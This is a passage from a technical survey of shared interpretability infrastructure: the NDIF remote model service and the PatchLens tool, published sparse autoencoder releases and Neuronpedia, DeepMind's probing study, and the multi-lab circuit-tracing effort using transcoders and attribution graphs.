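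NDIF's computers are at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. NSF's announcement named a new system there called DeltaAI, which AIwire (2024) describes as having 320 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips with 96 gigabytes of GPU memory each. NDIF now uses Delta, an older sister system. A third-party copy of NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*, from June 2026, lists one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four A40s each. That makes 32 GPUs in total, a modest number for a national facility.

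The usage figures come from NDIF itself. Its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists more than 100 universities and laboratories and more than 1,000 citations, and the June copy of its home page adds over 110 published papers and 1,200 members on its Discord server. The paper count covers both NDIF and NNsight, so it probably includes work that used the NNsight library on a group's own hardware. None of these figures shows how many people send requests to the service, or how many of them work on models they couldn't have run themselves.

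### PatchLens

NDIF's web application, Workbench, lets researchers run experiments on NDIF without programming. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) built another browser tool, PatchLens, for people with no background in machine learning. Three of the five authors are also on the NDIF team. PatchLens can use any language model that NDIF serves, from GPT-2 to the 405-billion-parameter Llama.

PatchLens uses a technique called the logit lens. A transformer normally converts its residual stream into scores for the next token only after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same conversion after every layer, which gives a rough idea of what the model would predict if it stopped there. PatchLens displays the results in a grid with a row for each input token and a column for each layer. Each cell contains the highest-scoring token.

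The user patches an activation by dragging a cell from one prompt's grid to another's. In the main example, the user takes a cell at layer 20 from "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and drops it on "The Colosseum is in the city of". Llama-3.1 70B then answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

Before designing PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues gave 13 philosophy graduate students a programming notebook that ran the logit lens on NDIF. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting, but they had trouble with the code and couldn't tell whether their findings would hold for other prompts. Ten students from a later year then tried the first version of PatchLens. Nine of them rated it on a standard usability questionnaire, and the average score was 51.9 out of 100, where 68 is the usual benchmark for acceptable usability. The researchers added more guidance within the tool before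 the main study.

That study randomly assigned 61 non-experts to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, a popular teaching tool that runs GPT-2 in the browser. The comparison of their knowledge test scores was inconclusive, and Lincroft and colleagues don't claim that PatchLens taught people more or that the two tools were equally good. The PatchLens group reported lower mental demand. In that group, 21 of 32 people wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of 29 in the other group. PatchLens's activities include a suggestion that learners try a prompt of their own, which may explain some of the difference.

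There is reasonable evidence that non-experts can use patching on a large model, but little evidence that they learn more by doing so. PatchLens also changes only one position in one layer for one pair of prompts, so a researcher would have to repeat this across layers, positions and many prompts before drawing a general conclusion.

### Which models and researchers NDIF leaves out

NDIF serves a selection of open-weight models. The June copy of its home page lists Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, as "warm". Presumably the hot models stay in GPU memory and the warm ones are loaded on request. The eight H200s have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory in total. At their usual precision, Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 gigabytes and DeepSeek R1 about 670, so the two wouldn't fit together.

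Researchers can also ask NDIF to load other models, including checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training). Granted AI's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) Project*, a funding listing, reproduces an older invitation to apply for a pilot of expanded model access. Loading on request makes the choice of models less restrictive, but a researcher who requests a large model must wait for it to load, which loses much of the time NDIF saves by keeping models ready. Loading on request could also help NDIF keep up with new releases, as the two largest models it advertises came out in July 2024 and January 2025.

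Eligibility is a firmer limit. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the NSF-funded computers are for research and education users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. The German group that built Murano, for example, would need a US collaborator to use them. Anyone can install NNsight, and the server software is open source too, so a university or government elsewhere could run its own version, though it would have to buy or rent the GPUs, the main expense NDIF spares its users.

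NDIF can't offer closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encourage companies to run similar services for their own models, and argue that this is technically feasible without giving the parameters away. They didn't test how much an outsider could work out from the activations, and a company might still worry about that. It could limit which values users can save, but that would also rule out some experiments researchers want to do.

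## Published dictionaries of model features and the Neuronpedia website

NDIF spares researchers from having to run a large model themselves. Studying the model's features also requires sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for it, and a full set takes more storage and computing power than most university groups have. SAEs are well suited to sharing because each one depends only on the model and the place in it where the activations come from. A group studying jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and a group studying arithmetic can use the same file.

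### How researchers train an SAE, and what it costs

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature values f, and the decoder turns f back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. The function σ sets most feature values to zero. Training adjusts the parameters to minimise

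loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, ‖f‖₀ (usually called L0) is the number of nonzero features. Each active feature adds λ to the loss, so using it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than λ. Neither term measures whether a person can understand the features. Researchers hope sparse features will be understandable, but have to check afterwards.

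*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) gives this objective for Google DeepMind's SAEs, although in practice the researchers penalised the squared distance from a target L0. Each feature in these SAEs has its own learned threshold, and σ sets any value below it to zero, so the number of active features varies from token to token. TopK, the other common design, keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero.

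Before training, a developer has to choose:

- The layer, and the place within it. The usual places are the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output.
- The size of the dictionary. A larger one can include features that a smaller one misses, but it may also split a broad feature into several narrow ones.
- The sparsity. With fewer active features, an activation is easier to read but the reconstruction is worse.

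No setting is best for every purpose, so developers train dictionaries with many combinations of settings. The resulting collections can be large. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model has 4,096 numbers per token in its residual stream, and the company's published dictionaries for it have 65,536 features each. The encoder and decoder each have 4,096 × 65,536 parameters, which comes to about 537 million per SAE for the two together. The set covers 36 layers at two sparsity levels, so it contains 72 SAEs with nearly 39 billion parameters, almost five times as many as the model.

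The activations take up even more space. At two bytes per number, saving Qwen3-8B's residual stream at all 36 layers for a billion tokens of text would need about 295 terabytes. A billion tokens isn't unusual. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) set aside that many for evaluation alone. Even with 14 Nvidia H20 GPUs, they trained SAEs for only the first nine layers of Qwen3-8B.

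The largest published set of feature dictionaries is Gemma Scope 2. According to Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. These figures don't convert directly into money or GPU hours.

### The main releases

Google DeepMind (2024) announced the first Gemma Scope in July 2024, with hundreds of SAEs for the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University in Shanghai, followed in October with *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), a set of 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1 8B. The team says it wants to reduce the need for other groups to train the same SAEs again.

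| Release | Models | Places in each layer | Features per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope, October 2024 | Llama-3.1 8B | residual stream and sublayers | 32K or 128K |
| Gemma Scope 2, December 2025 | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270M to 27B | residual stream, MLP output, attention output | 16K to 1M |
| Qwen-Scope, May 2026 | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | residual stream | 32K to 128K |
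| Qwen3-Instruct SAE, June 2026 | chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | the same three as Gemma Scope 2 (for 8B, residual stream only) | 16K or 65K for the 1.7B model |

Gemma Scope 2 covers the base and chat versions of each Gemma 3 size, ten models in all. Every layer has SAEs at three places, in two dictionary sizes (about 16,000 and 262,000 features) and at two sparsity levels. That makes 12 SAEs and about 1.7 million features per layer. The number of distinct concepts is probably much lower, since SAEs trained on the same activations are likely to find many of the same ones. Four layers in each model have a wider choice of settings, including residual-stream dictionaries of up to a million features.

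The release also includes transcoders for every layer, but it includes cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest model sizes, because the number of decoder parameters they need grows with the square of the number of layers. Each layer's features contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones, so a 30-layer model needs 465 sets of decoder parameters, compared with 30 for separate transcoders.

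Alibaba's Qwen team published its own set of SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). The listed settings add up to 544 SAEs with about 37 million features. The two mixture-of-experts models have the largest dictionaries. Most of the SAEs are for base models. The team trained the SAEs on Alibaba's in-house data, so outsiders can't repeat the training exactly. He, Wang and colleagues, another group at Alibaba, worked on the chat versions of Qwen3 at about the same time and used public text. In June they promised to release their code and SAEs in the coming months.

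Published dictionaries differ more in their terms of use than in their methods. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 under CC BY 4.0, a standard licence that allows almost any use with credit. Qwen's model card lists the company's own licence. In a separate warning, Qwen prohibits interfering with a model's capabilities except for scientific research, and prohibits generating and spreading content that violates "socialist core values". The warning also reserves the final interpretation to the project owner. A safety researcher who steered a Qwen model into writing hate speech and published examples might break the content rule, even if the purpose was research.

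### SAELens

Decode Research maintains SAELens, the SAE training and loading library that Murano uses. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* model card shows how to load an SAE with one call, `SAE.from_pretrained`, which takes the name of a release and the identifier of an SAE within it. The same call loads other developers' SAEs, so a script that analyses Gemma features needs few changes to analyse Qwen features.

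The SAELens registry of published SAEs records the same fields for each one. In Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b*, the registry page for one of the Qwen models, the entry for layer 5 lists 81,920 features and gives the SAE's location in the model by both its TransformerLens and Hugging Face names. Recording the location prevents a mistake that would be easy to miss, because activations from layers 5 and 6 have the same size. An SAE for layer 5 would therefore accept input from layer 6 and return a list of features, most of them probably wrong.

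Developers also prepare activations differently before training, and a common loading call can't fully solve that. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a test of published SAEs, lists some of the differences. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 require users to centre and normalise the activations first. McDougall and colleagues also rescaled activations during training, but then built the scaling into the SAE's parameters so that users don't have to rescale them.

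The Qwen team removed extremely large activations, which appeared most often at the first token of a text, but didn't publish the threshold. Without it, software can't reproduce this step automatically, and two researchers who evaluate the same Qwen SAE on the same text may exclude different tokens and get different reconstruction scores.

### One feature on Neuronpedia

A downloaded SAE is a set of unlabelled directions. Neuronpedia shows what activates each of them, and users can search its database of more than 50 million features and other directions. One of Google DeepMind's examples from Gemma Scope 2 is a feature that seems to represent online scams and fraudulent emails.

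A feature's page shows the passages where the feature is most active, with its activation at each token. It also shows how often the feature is active and which output tokens its direction makes more likely. For the scam feature, a user would expect to see passages from phishing emails and warnings about them.

The page usually also has a short label written by a language model. *Qwen-Scope* describes the standard method, which is to give a capable language model texts on which the feature is strongly active and ask it to summarise what they have in common. McDougall and colleagues test the label by giving a model the label and a shuffled list of texts, and asking it to pick out the ones that activate the feature. If the model does well, the label has some predictive value.

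The strongest examples of the scam feature might fit "online scams", "urgent requests for money" and "emails from strangers" equally well. The user can type in a genuine message from a bank to see whether the feature responds to that too. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that weak activations often don't seem interpretable, and that not all the features that respond to an arbitrary sentence on Neuronpedia match a crisp explanation.

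The Qwen team found features that became much more active when a model got stuck repeating itself. The team expected harmless repetition to involve different features, but the same ones were also active when a user asked the model to repeat a question, or when it copied out the options in a multiple-choice test. A label like "endless repetition" would have fit the examples of the model getting stuck, but it would have been wrong for the features because they were also active during harmless repetition.

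Average label scores can also mislead. Suppose one feature is active on 10% of tokens and 999 others are each active on 0.01%. If only the first has no clear meaning, 99.9% of the features have good labels, but the first accounts for about half of all activations. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest weighting the scores by how often each feature is active. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on very frequent features, which eliminated those active on more than 10% of tokens.

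Steering tests whether a feature's direction affects the output. On Neuronpedia, the user picks a feature and a strength, and the site steers the model as it writes. The user can also fix the random seed to make the steered text easier to compare with unsteered text. If adding the scam feature to a conversation about holidays made the model bring up fake lotteries, that would support the label, but it wouldn't show that the model normally relies on this direction when it writes about fraud.

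The Qwen team published a more thorough test. In one example, a model answering in English suddenly switched to Chinese, and the most active features included number 6159, which the team identified as a Chinese-language feature. Suppressing it removed the Chinese text. The team then subtracted the Chinese feature's direction from the activations just before unwanted language switches in many responses. Larger subtractions prevented more switches. Subtracting the feature for an unrelated language had almost no effect, which matters because any large enough change to a model's activations can disrupt its output.

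Neuronpedia doesn't let visitors test their own text on every model. Its *Qwen Scope* page for the Qwen3.5-2B features shows examples but doesn't have this option enabled. Visitors who want it can contact the site's team.

### Who runs Neuronpedia and who publishes there

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer who had founded a privacy company, created Neuronpedia in 2023. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) names Decode Research as the operator, Lin as the main contributor and Ashgro Inc as the fiscal sponsor (an organisation that handles a project's money and legal status). Neuronpedia's home page lists Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund among its supporters.

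Neuronpedia became open source on 31 March 2025. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) announced the release of the code and 4 terabytes of data. Other groups can therefore run their own copy, and much of the work would survive if Decode Research ran out of money.

The site hosts releases from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba, OpenMOSS, Goodfire, EleutherAI, Apollo Research and Stanford's language-processing group, as well as from individuals. David Chanin has five, including the SAEs listed for Gemma 4, the generation after the one that Gemma Scope 2 covers. Anthropic, a funder of the site, is also its most prominent contributor, with five of the nine releases featured on the home page coming from the company or its fellowship programme.

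Many of the newer releases on Neuronpedia aren't SAEs. The site hosts attribution graphs, Anthropic's HeadVis and a collection of 8.6 million MLP neurons. In April 2026, Neuronpedia announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, that it had added OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers. OpenAI trained these models with most of their parameters set to zero, so each part connects to only a few others and researchers can trace circuits more easily. This approach requires training a new model, whereas an SAE is used to interpret one that has already been trained. The site still lists the release as a beta.

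### Google DeepMind's decision to give SAEs lower priority

Nine months before Gemma Scope 2 came out, the team that made it announced that it was moving away from fundamental research on SAEs. Smith and colleagues explained why in a March 2025 post. They reasoned that if SAEs were to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting deception, SAEs should already let researchers do something useful that simpler methods couldn't. So they chose the practical task of detecting whether a user's prompt has harmful intent.

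The team used activations from layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2 to compare an ordinary linear probe on the full activation with a probe that could use only the values of a few SAE features. They expected the SAE probe to generalise better because it had less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

The training set had 4,046 prompts, and the hardest test had 3,850 from different sources. That test included jailbreaks that the probes hadn't encountered, and harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request to repeat a harmful question in capital letters. The results went against the SAEs:

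- The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the hardest test.
- A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't even fit the training data.
- A probe on about 20 features did well on prompts like those in training but distinctly worse on the new ones.
- Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.
- A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one on the original activation, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

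The SAEs did help in one way, by revealing formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as ending in brackets, that a probe could use as a shortcut. The team fixed these differences before running the comparison, and notes that it could plausibly have found them without SAEs.

Smith and colleagues said that this result alone wouldn't have changed their priorities. They also cited disappointing results from other projects on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. One of these, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), found that simple methods without SAEs could match several apparent successes. (Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both this project and the Smith team's, so the two aren't fully independent.) Smith and colleagues also pointed to known flaws in SAEs, such as absorption, in which a narrow feature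 takes over some of the cases that a broader one should respond to. They concluded that SAEs were unlikely to be a "game-changer" soon and speculated that the field had over-invested in them.

Samuel Marks, who co-wrote the study of truth directions that Murano reproduced, disagreed with part of this reasoning in the comments. He argued that even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. If so, the experiment tests whether classifiers benefit from using only a few concepts, and we can learn little from it about the quality of SAEs. He thought a fairer test would have a person read the features and decide which ones the probe should ignore.

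One of the post's authors replied that the size of the gap still counted against SAEs, because their probes should at least have come close if the SAEs had found the right concepts. Marks's objection is a good one for the probing test, but it doesn't explain why so few other practical uses had beaten simple alternatives by then. Marks accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts should change their minds.

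The team released Gemma Scope 2 after making fundamental SAE research a lower priority, but it had never said it would stop using SAEs. Smith and colleagues still thought SAEs were useful for investigating strange behaviour in models and finding problems in datasets. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team's note on the release, repeats that fundamental SAE research has lower priority but says the team hopes the community will still find the tools useful. McDougall and colleagues say they are more interested in large-scale circuit analysis and real-world debugging than in new SAE designs. Their list of open problems includes finding tasks on which researchers can compare SAEs with simple baselines.

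The team also drew on the negative results when it built the second Gemma Scope. The SAEs for chat models in the first release were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts. For the second, McDougall and colleagues took SAEs trained on the base models and trained them further on real conversations, as Smith and colleagues had recommended. They also used Matryoshka training, which Smith and colleagues had singled out as a promising way to reduce absorption.

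Another reason to publish SAEs, even if they are only moderately useful, is that other researchers then don't have to train their own. Smith and colleagues describe the up-front investment in training SAEs as major, and a researcher investigating one puzzling behaviour would rarely make it when a linear probe takes far fewer resources. With Gemma Scope 2, that researcher can download an SAE and try it alongside a probe.

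## Circuit tracing as a project of several laboratories

An SAE can list the features that are active when a model answers a question, but it doesn't show how one feature leads to the next. Circuit tracing tries to show this for a single prompt by producing an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influenced one another and, in turn, the model's output.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) describes Anthropic's version of the method and its use on a small 18-layer model and Claude Haiku 3.5. A companion paper presents nine case studies of Haiku using the method, on subjects such as planning, hallucination and refusals. Haiku is a closed model, so nobody outside the company could check those case studies directly.

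The method already had roots in more than one organisation. In their Anthropic paper, Ameisen and colleagues say the core logic is essentially that of *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024). Dunefsky and colleagues thank Joshua Batson, later the senior author of the Anthropic paper, for the discussion that got them interested in transcoders.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version two months later. Michael Hanna, of the University of Amsterdam, and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library, circuit-tracer, as participants in the Anthropic Fellows programme, with Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors. Decode Research built it into Neuronpedia. The first graphs of Gemma 2 used transcoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, so the release depended on three organisations from the start. By default, circuit-tracer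 accesses models through TransformerLens, and NNsight is a slower, experimental alternative.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) report that no public implementation of the circuit-tracing algorithm existed when they began work on their library, *circuit-tracer*. Transcoders are often much larger than the model they describe, so the library keeps their decoders on disk and loads them only when needed. This lets the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 fit on a GPU with 15 gigabytes of memory, which Google Colab offers free. The library works with models of up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open software for finding feature circuits handled at most 2 billion.

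### From a prompt to a tested graph

The researchers start by replacing the model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ the feature activations and ŷ_ℓ the predicted MLP output:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ a_1 + W_dec,2→ℓ a_2 + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs also use a JumpReLU threshold. Ameisen and colleagues trained a CLT with 30 million features for Haiku. On average, 235 features were active per token, and the reconstruction error was 21.7%. Their largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of 11.5%.

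These errors add up from layer to layer. When the researchers replaced the 18-layer model's MLP blocks with its largest CLT, the top prediction matched the original model's on about half of the test prompts, which excluded easy ones where the original's confidence was above 80%. So for each prompt, they add back the difference between every MLP block's real output and the CLT's version of it. The corrected model gives exactly the original output on that prompt. The differences appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs or interpretation.

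Next they freeze the attention patterns and each normalisation step's divisor at their values from the ordinary run. These are the other places where the model's computation isn't linear. With them fixed, the input to any feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error nodes.

The contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

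where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up all the direct routes from s to t, including those that pass through attention heads. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2 to the total that decides whether "Texas" becomes active. The software gets every contribution to one target from a single backward pass, the same kind of computation that finds gradients in training.

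Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every connection and rescale each node's inputs to sum to 1, which gives a matrix M. Its square M² measures influence along paths of two steps, M³ along paths of three, and so on, so the total influence of each node on each other node is

B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

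They then prune the nodes and connections with the least influence on the output. One graph, for a prompt that asks for an acronym, had 236 nodes under light pruning and 55 at the default setting. Its completeness score, which measures how much of the input to important nodes doesn't come from errors, fell from 0.87 to 0.70.

The features that remain often overlap. In "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which Anthropic's model completes with "DAG", three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, so the researchers treat the three features as one group, called a supernode. They group features by hand, and no automatic method they tried produced all the groupings they needed.

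The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers finish by testing it on the original model. They suppress or strengthen a supernode there and check whether the later supernodes and the output change as the graph predicts.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The best-known example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model should complete with "Austin". It could first identify Texas as the state containing Dallas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

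Anthropic's companion paper found a "Texas" step in Haiku. Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 2B with an open CLT of 2.5 million features and also found "Texas" features. For a prompt about Oakland, they found "California" features.

They then gave the model the Dallas prompt, multiplied the activations of the "Texas" features by −4 and set the "California" features to ten times their original value (presumably their value on the Oakland prompt, since they should be inactive on the Dallas prompt). The probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1% to 8.7%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30.3%.

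Neuronpedia's users can run similar tests in a browser. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, suppressed the two groups separately:

| Change | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| none | Austin |
| suppress "capital" | Texas |
| suppress "Texas" | Albany |
| add a California feature | Sacramento |

Without the "capital" group, the model still connects Dallas to Texas but answers "Texas" instead of naming the capital. Without the "Texas" group, it still names a state capital, but New York's. These errors suggest that each group contributes a specific part of the answer, since crude damage to the model would more likely have produced an unrelated word.

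Lin calls this strong evidence but not proof, which seems fair. The graph for Gemma also has shortcuts that go straight from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses both possible methods at once. As with any steering test, the result doesn't show how much the model normally relies on the "Texas" features.

### What error nodes and frozen attention leave out

In some graphs, error nodes hide the computation that researchers want to study. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware, written in scrambled capital letters, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The CLT's training data probably contained little text like this. Such gaps are a problem for safety research, because people who try to get around a model's training often use strange text.

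Freezing attention has a more predictable drawback. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". An attention head attends to the earlier "Sally" because the word before it was also "Aunt". The graph shows only a connection from the earlier "Sally" to the output, not why the head attended there. The same problem should arise on the IOI task, since the heads that copy the right name depend on earlier heads to direct their attention. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases because of this limitation.

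The graphs also leave out inactive features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which other features switch off when the model recognises a name. To explain why Haiku made up an answer, a researcher has to know why these "unable to answer" features were inactive, and a graph of active features doesn't show that. Ameisen and colleagues worked around this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

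Finally, a CLT can reach the right output by a different route from the model. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and leaves Copenhagen's country to be filled in, per-layer transcoders (PLTs) showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other over several layers. The CLT reduced this chain to a few features in the first layer. The CLT's version is easier to read, but it is wrong if the model builds up the answer gradually.

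Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions in the real model. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect measured when the first feature was removed. They also compared whole patterns of change after an intervention. The substitute and the original agreed fairly well one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less after many layers.

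### The joint post of August 2025

In August 2025, 18 researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research published a joint report on Neuronpedia, *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). The organisations had brought different things to it:

- Anthropic supplied the original method and the mentors for circuit-tracer, and its Fellows trained several new sets of transcoders for it.
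- EleutherAI wrote a second open program for attribution graphs, Attribute, and a library for training CLTs on a small number of GPUs. It also compared ways of multiplying matrices that are mostly zeros, which takes up much of the training time. The fastest took 0.84 seconds on a test where the slowest took 8.35.
- Google DeepMind contributed a method for training CLTs in JAX, its usual programming framework.
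- Goodfire wrote its own CLT software for internal use and applied it to GPT-2.
- Decode hosted the graphs, and its science lead, Curt Tigges, co-wrote the comparison of transcoders.

Lin, who took part, writes that four teams divided the work of developing, training and testing eleven types of transcoder. Lindsey and colleagues credit that part of the post to five people but don't say which team trained which type.

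The main comparison used GPT-2 Small. The teams trained each type of transcoder on 100 million tokens and kept the number of parameters roughly equal, so a PLT had about 131,000 features per layer and a CLT about 33,000. They made attribution graphs for 260 prompts and calculated a replacement score for each graph, which is the share of the influence on the output that began at the prompt's tokens instead of at an error node.

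| Type | What is different | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer (CLT) | each feature contributes to its own layer and all later ones | generally the best |
| Per-layer (PLT) | each feature contributes to one layer | worse, but not dramatically |
| PLT with a skip connection | adds a direct linear route from input to output | no clear gain on GPT-2 |
| Incremental CLT | features share decoders, which saves computation | similar to a PLT |
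| Incremental CLT with a skip connection | combines the two changes | similar to a CLT |

Anthropic had reported a larger gap on one example prompt for its 18-layer model, where the CLT graph scored 0.61 and the PLT graph 0.37. The smaller gap on GPT-2 matters to groups with little money, because PLTs are much cheaper to train and a researcher can train them one layer at a time.

Skip connections illustrate why the teams didn't simply choose the transcoder with the lowest reconstruction error. Adding one reduced that error, but usually not the share of influence that began at error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the skip connection passes on errors from earlier layers.

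Another attempt failed in a similar way. The teams trained a set of transcoders further to bring the substitute model's predictions closer to the original model's. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705, so the graphs got slightly worse.

The teams found that it is better to train transcoders with 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, and then prune, than to train them to be that sparse from the start. They also found that they could skip the standard step of shuffling the training data. Shuffling a billion tokens' worth of activations from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model requires storing more than 130 terabytes, and skipping it made training less stable but barely affected the result.

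### Which findings replicated, and where results diverged

Lindsey and colleagues write that the new implementations reproduced many of the original findings. Gemma 2 2B showed the two-step Dallas reasoning and had separate features for a concept and for the language of the answer. Hanna and colleagues demonstrated this separation with the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", which Gemma continues with "baloncesto". When they suppressed the Spanish features, the model continued in English about the Boston Celtics.

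These replications cover the method and some general patterns, but they can't confirm the particular circuits that Anthropic found in Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues concede that small models' behaviours are often less exciting.

The post doesn't record any open disagreement among its authors, but some of their results point in different directions:

- Skip connections gave no clear advantage on GPT-2 but did give one on Llama 3.2 1B, though not enough to match a CLT.
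- Goodfire traced how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Its researchers found many features that work only for a narrow range of years, along with one that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which is no help at all. An earlier study by Hanna and others had given a somewhat different picture of the same behaviour. Goodfire's researchers put the difference down partly to the way sparse transcoders divide up a computation.
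- Other researchers had found evidence that models represent numbers on a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead contain "lookup table" features, each for a certain combination of inputs, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9.

The two accounts of addition may both be right. Lindsey and colleagues explain that training a transcoder preserves information but not geometry, so it can break a smooth curve into many separate features. A graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not how it adds in general. Finding the general rule requires comparing many graphs, and in 2025 there was no established way to combine them.

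Neuronpedia's users had generated more than 7,000 graphs by the time the post came out, each for a prompt of at most 64 tokens.

### Tracing through attention

Anthropic published a partial answer to the attention problem in July 2025. From the residual stream x, a head's query and key matrices give a score for how much position i attends to position j:

score = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

If each x is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs, with one feature from each position. For the second "Aunt" in the earlier prompt, an important pair might be "the current word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) used these interactions to explain attention patterns and added the results to attribution graphs. The drawback is the number of pairs, as 100 active features at each position give 10,000.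 When the joint post came out a week later, nobody had reproduced this work on an open model.

OpenMOSS, the Fudan University team behind Llama Scope, replaced the attention layers as well, using low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), which breaks attention into many small units, only a few of which are active at once. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combined Lorsa with transcoders in an early test on a two-layer model and recovered the circuit for the "Aunt Sally" kind of copying, one of the few things that weak model could do.

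By April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) had announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could generate graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B. Their example uses the Dallas prompt again, but the graph now includes attention units alongside the transcoder features. Selecting a unit shows the features and pairs of features that contributed most to its attending from one position to another. Neuronpedia labels one unit in layer 26 "say Texas", and the tokens the unit promotes most include "Texas", "Texans", "Houston" and "Dallas". Tracing attention in this way fills the largest gap in the original method, though so far only for a model with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

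### Newer models, and a challenge to transcoders

The same April update let circuit-tracer load transcoders from Meta. Zheng Zhao, whose group had trained them, worked with Hanna on the change. A 2026 package page for an outside copy of circuit-tracer also lists transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters and for GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

Other groups have built on the shared code without joining the collaboration. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) compares graphs to locate the effects of editing a single fact, such as changing the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, and displays them in a modified copy of Anthropic's interface. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to how Gemma 3 4B processes images. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is another library for training CLTs, supported by a German research ministry.

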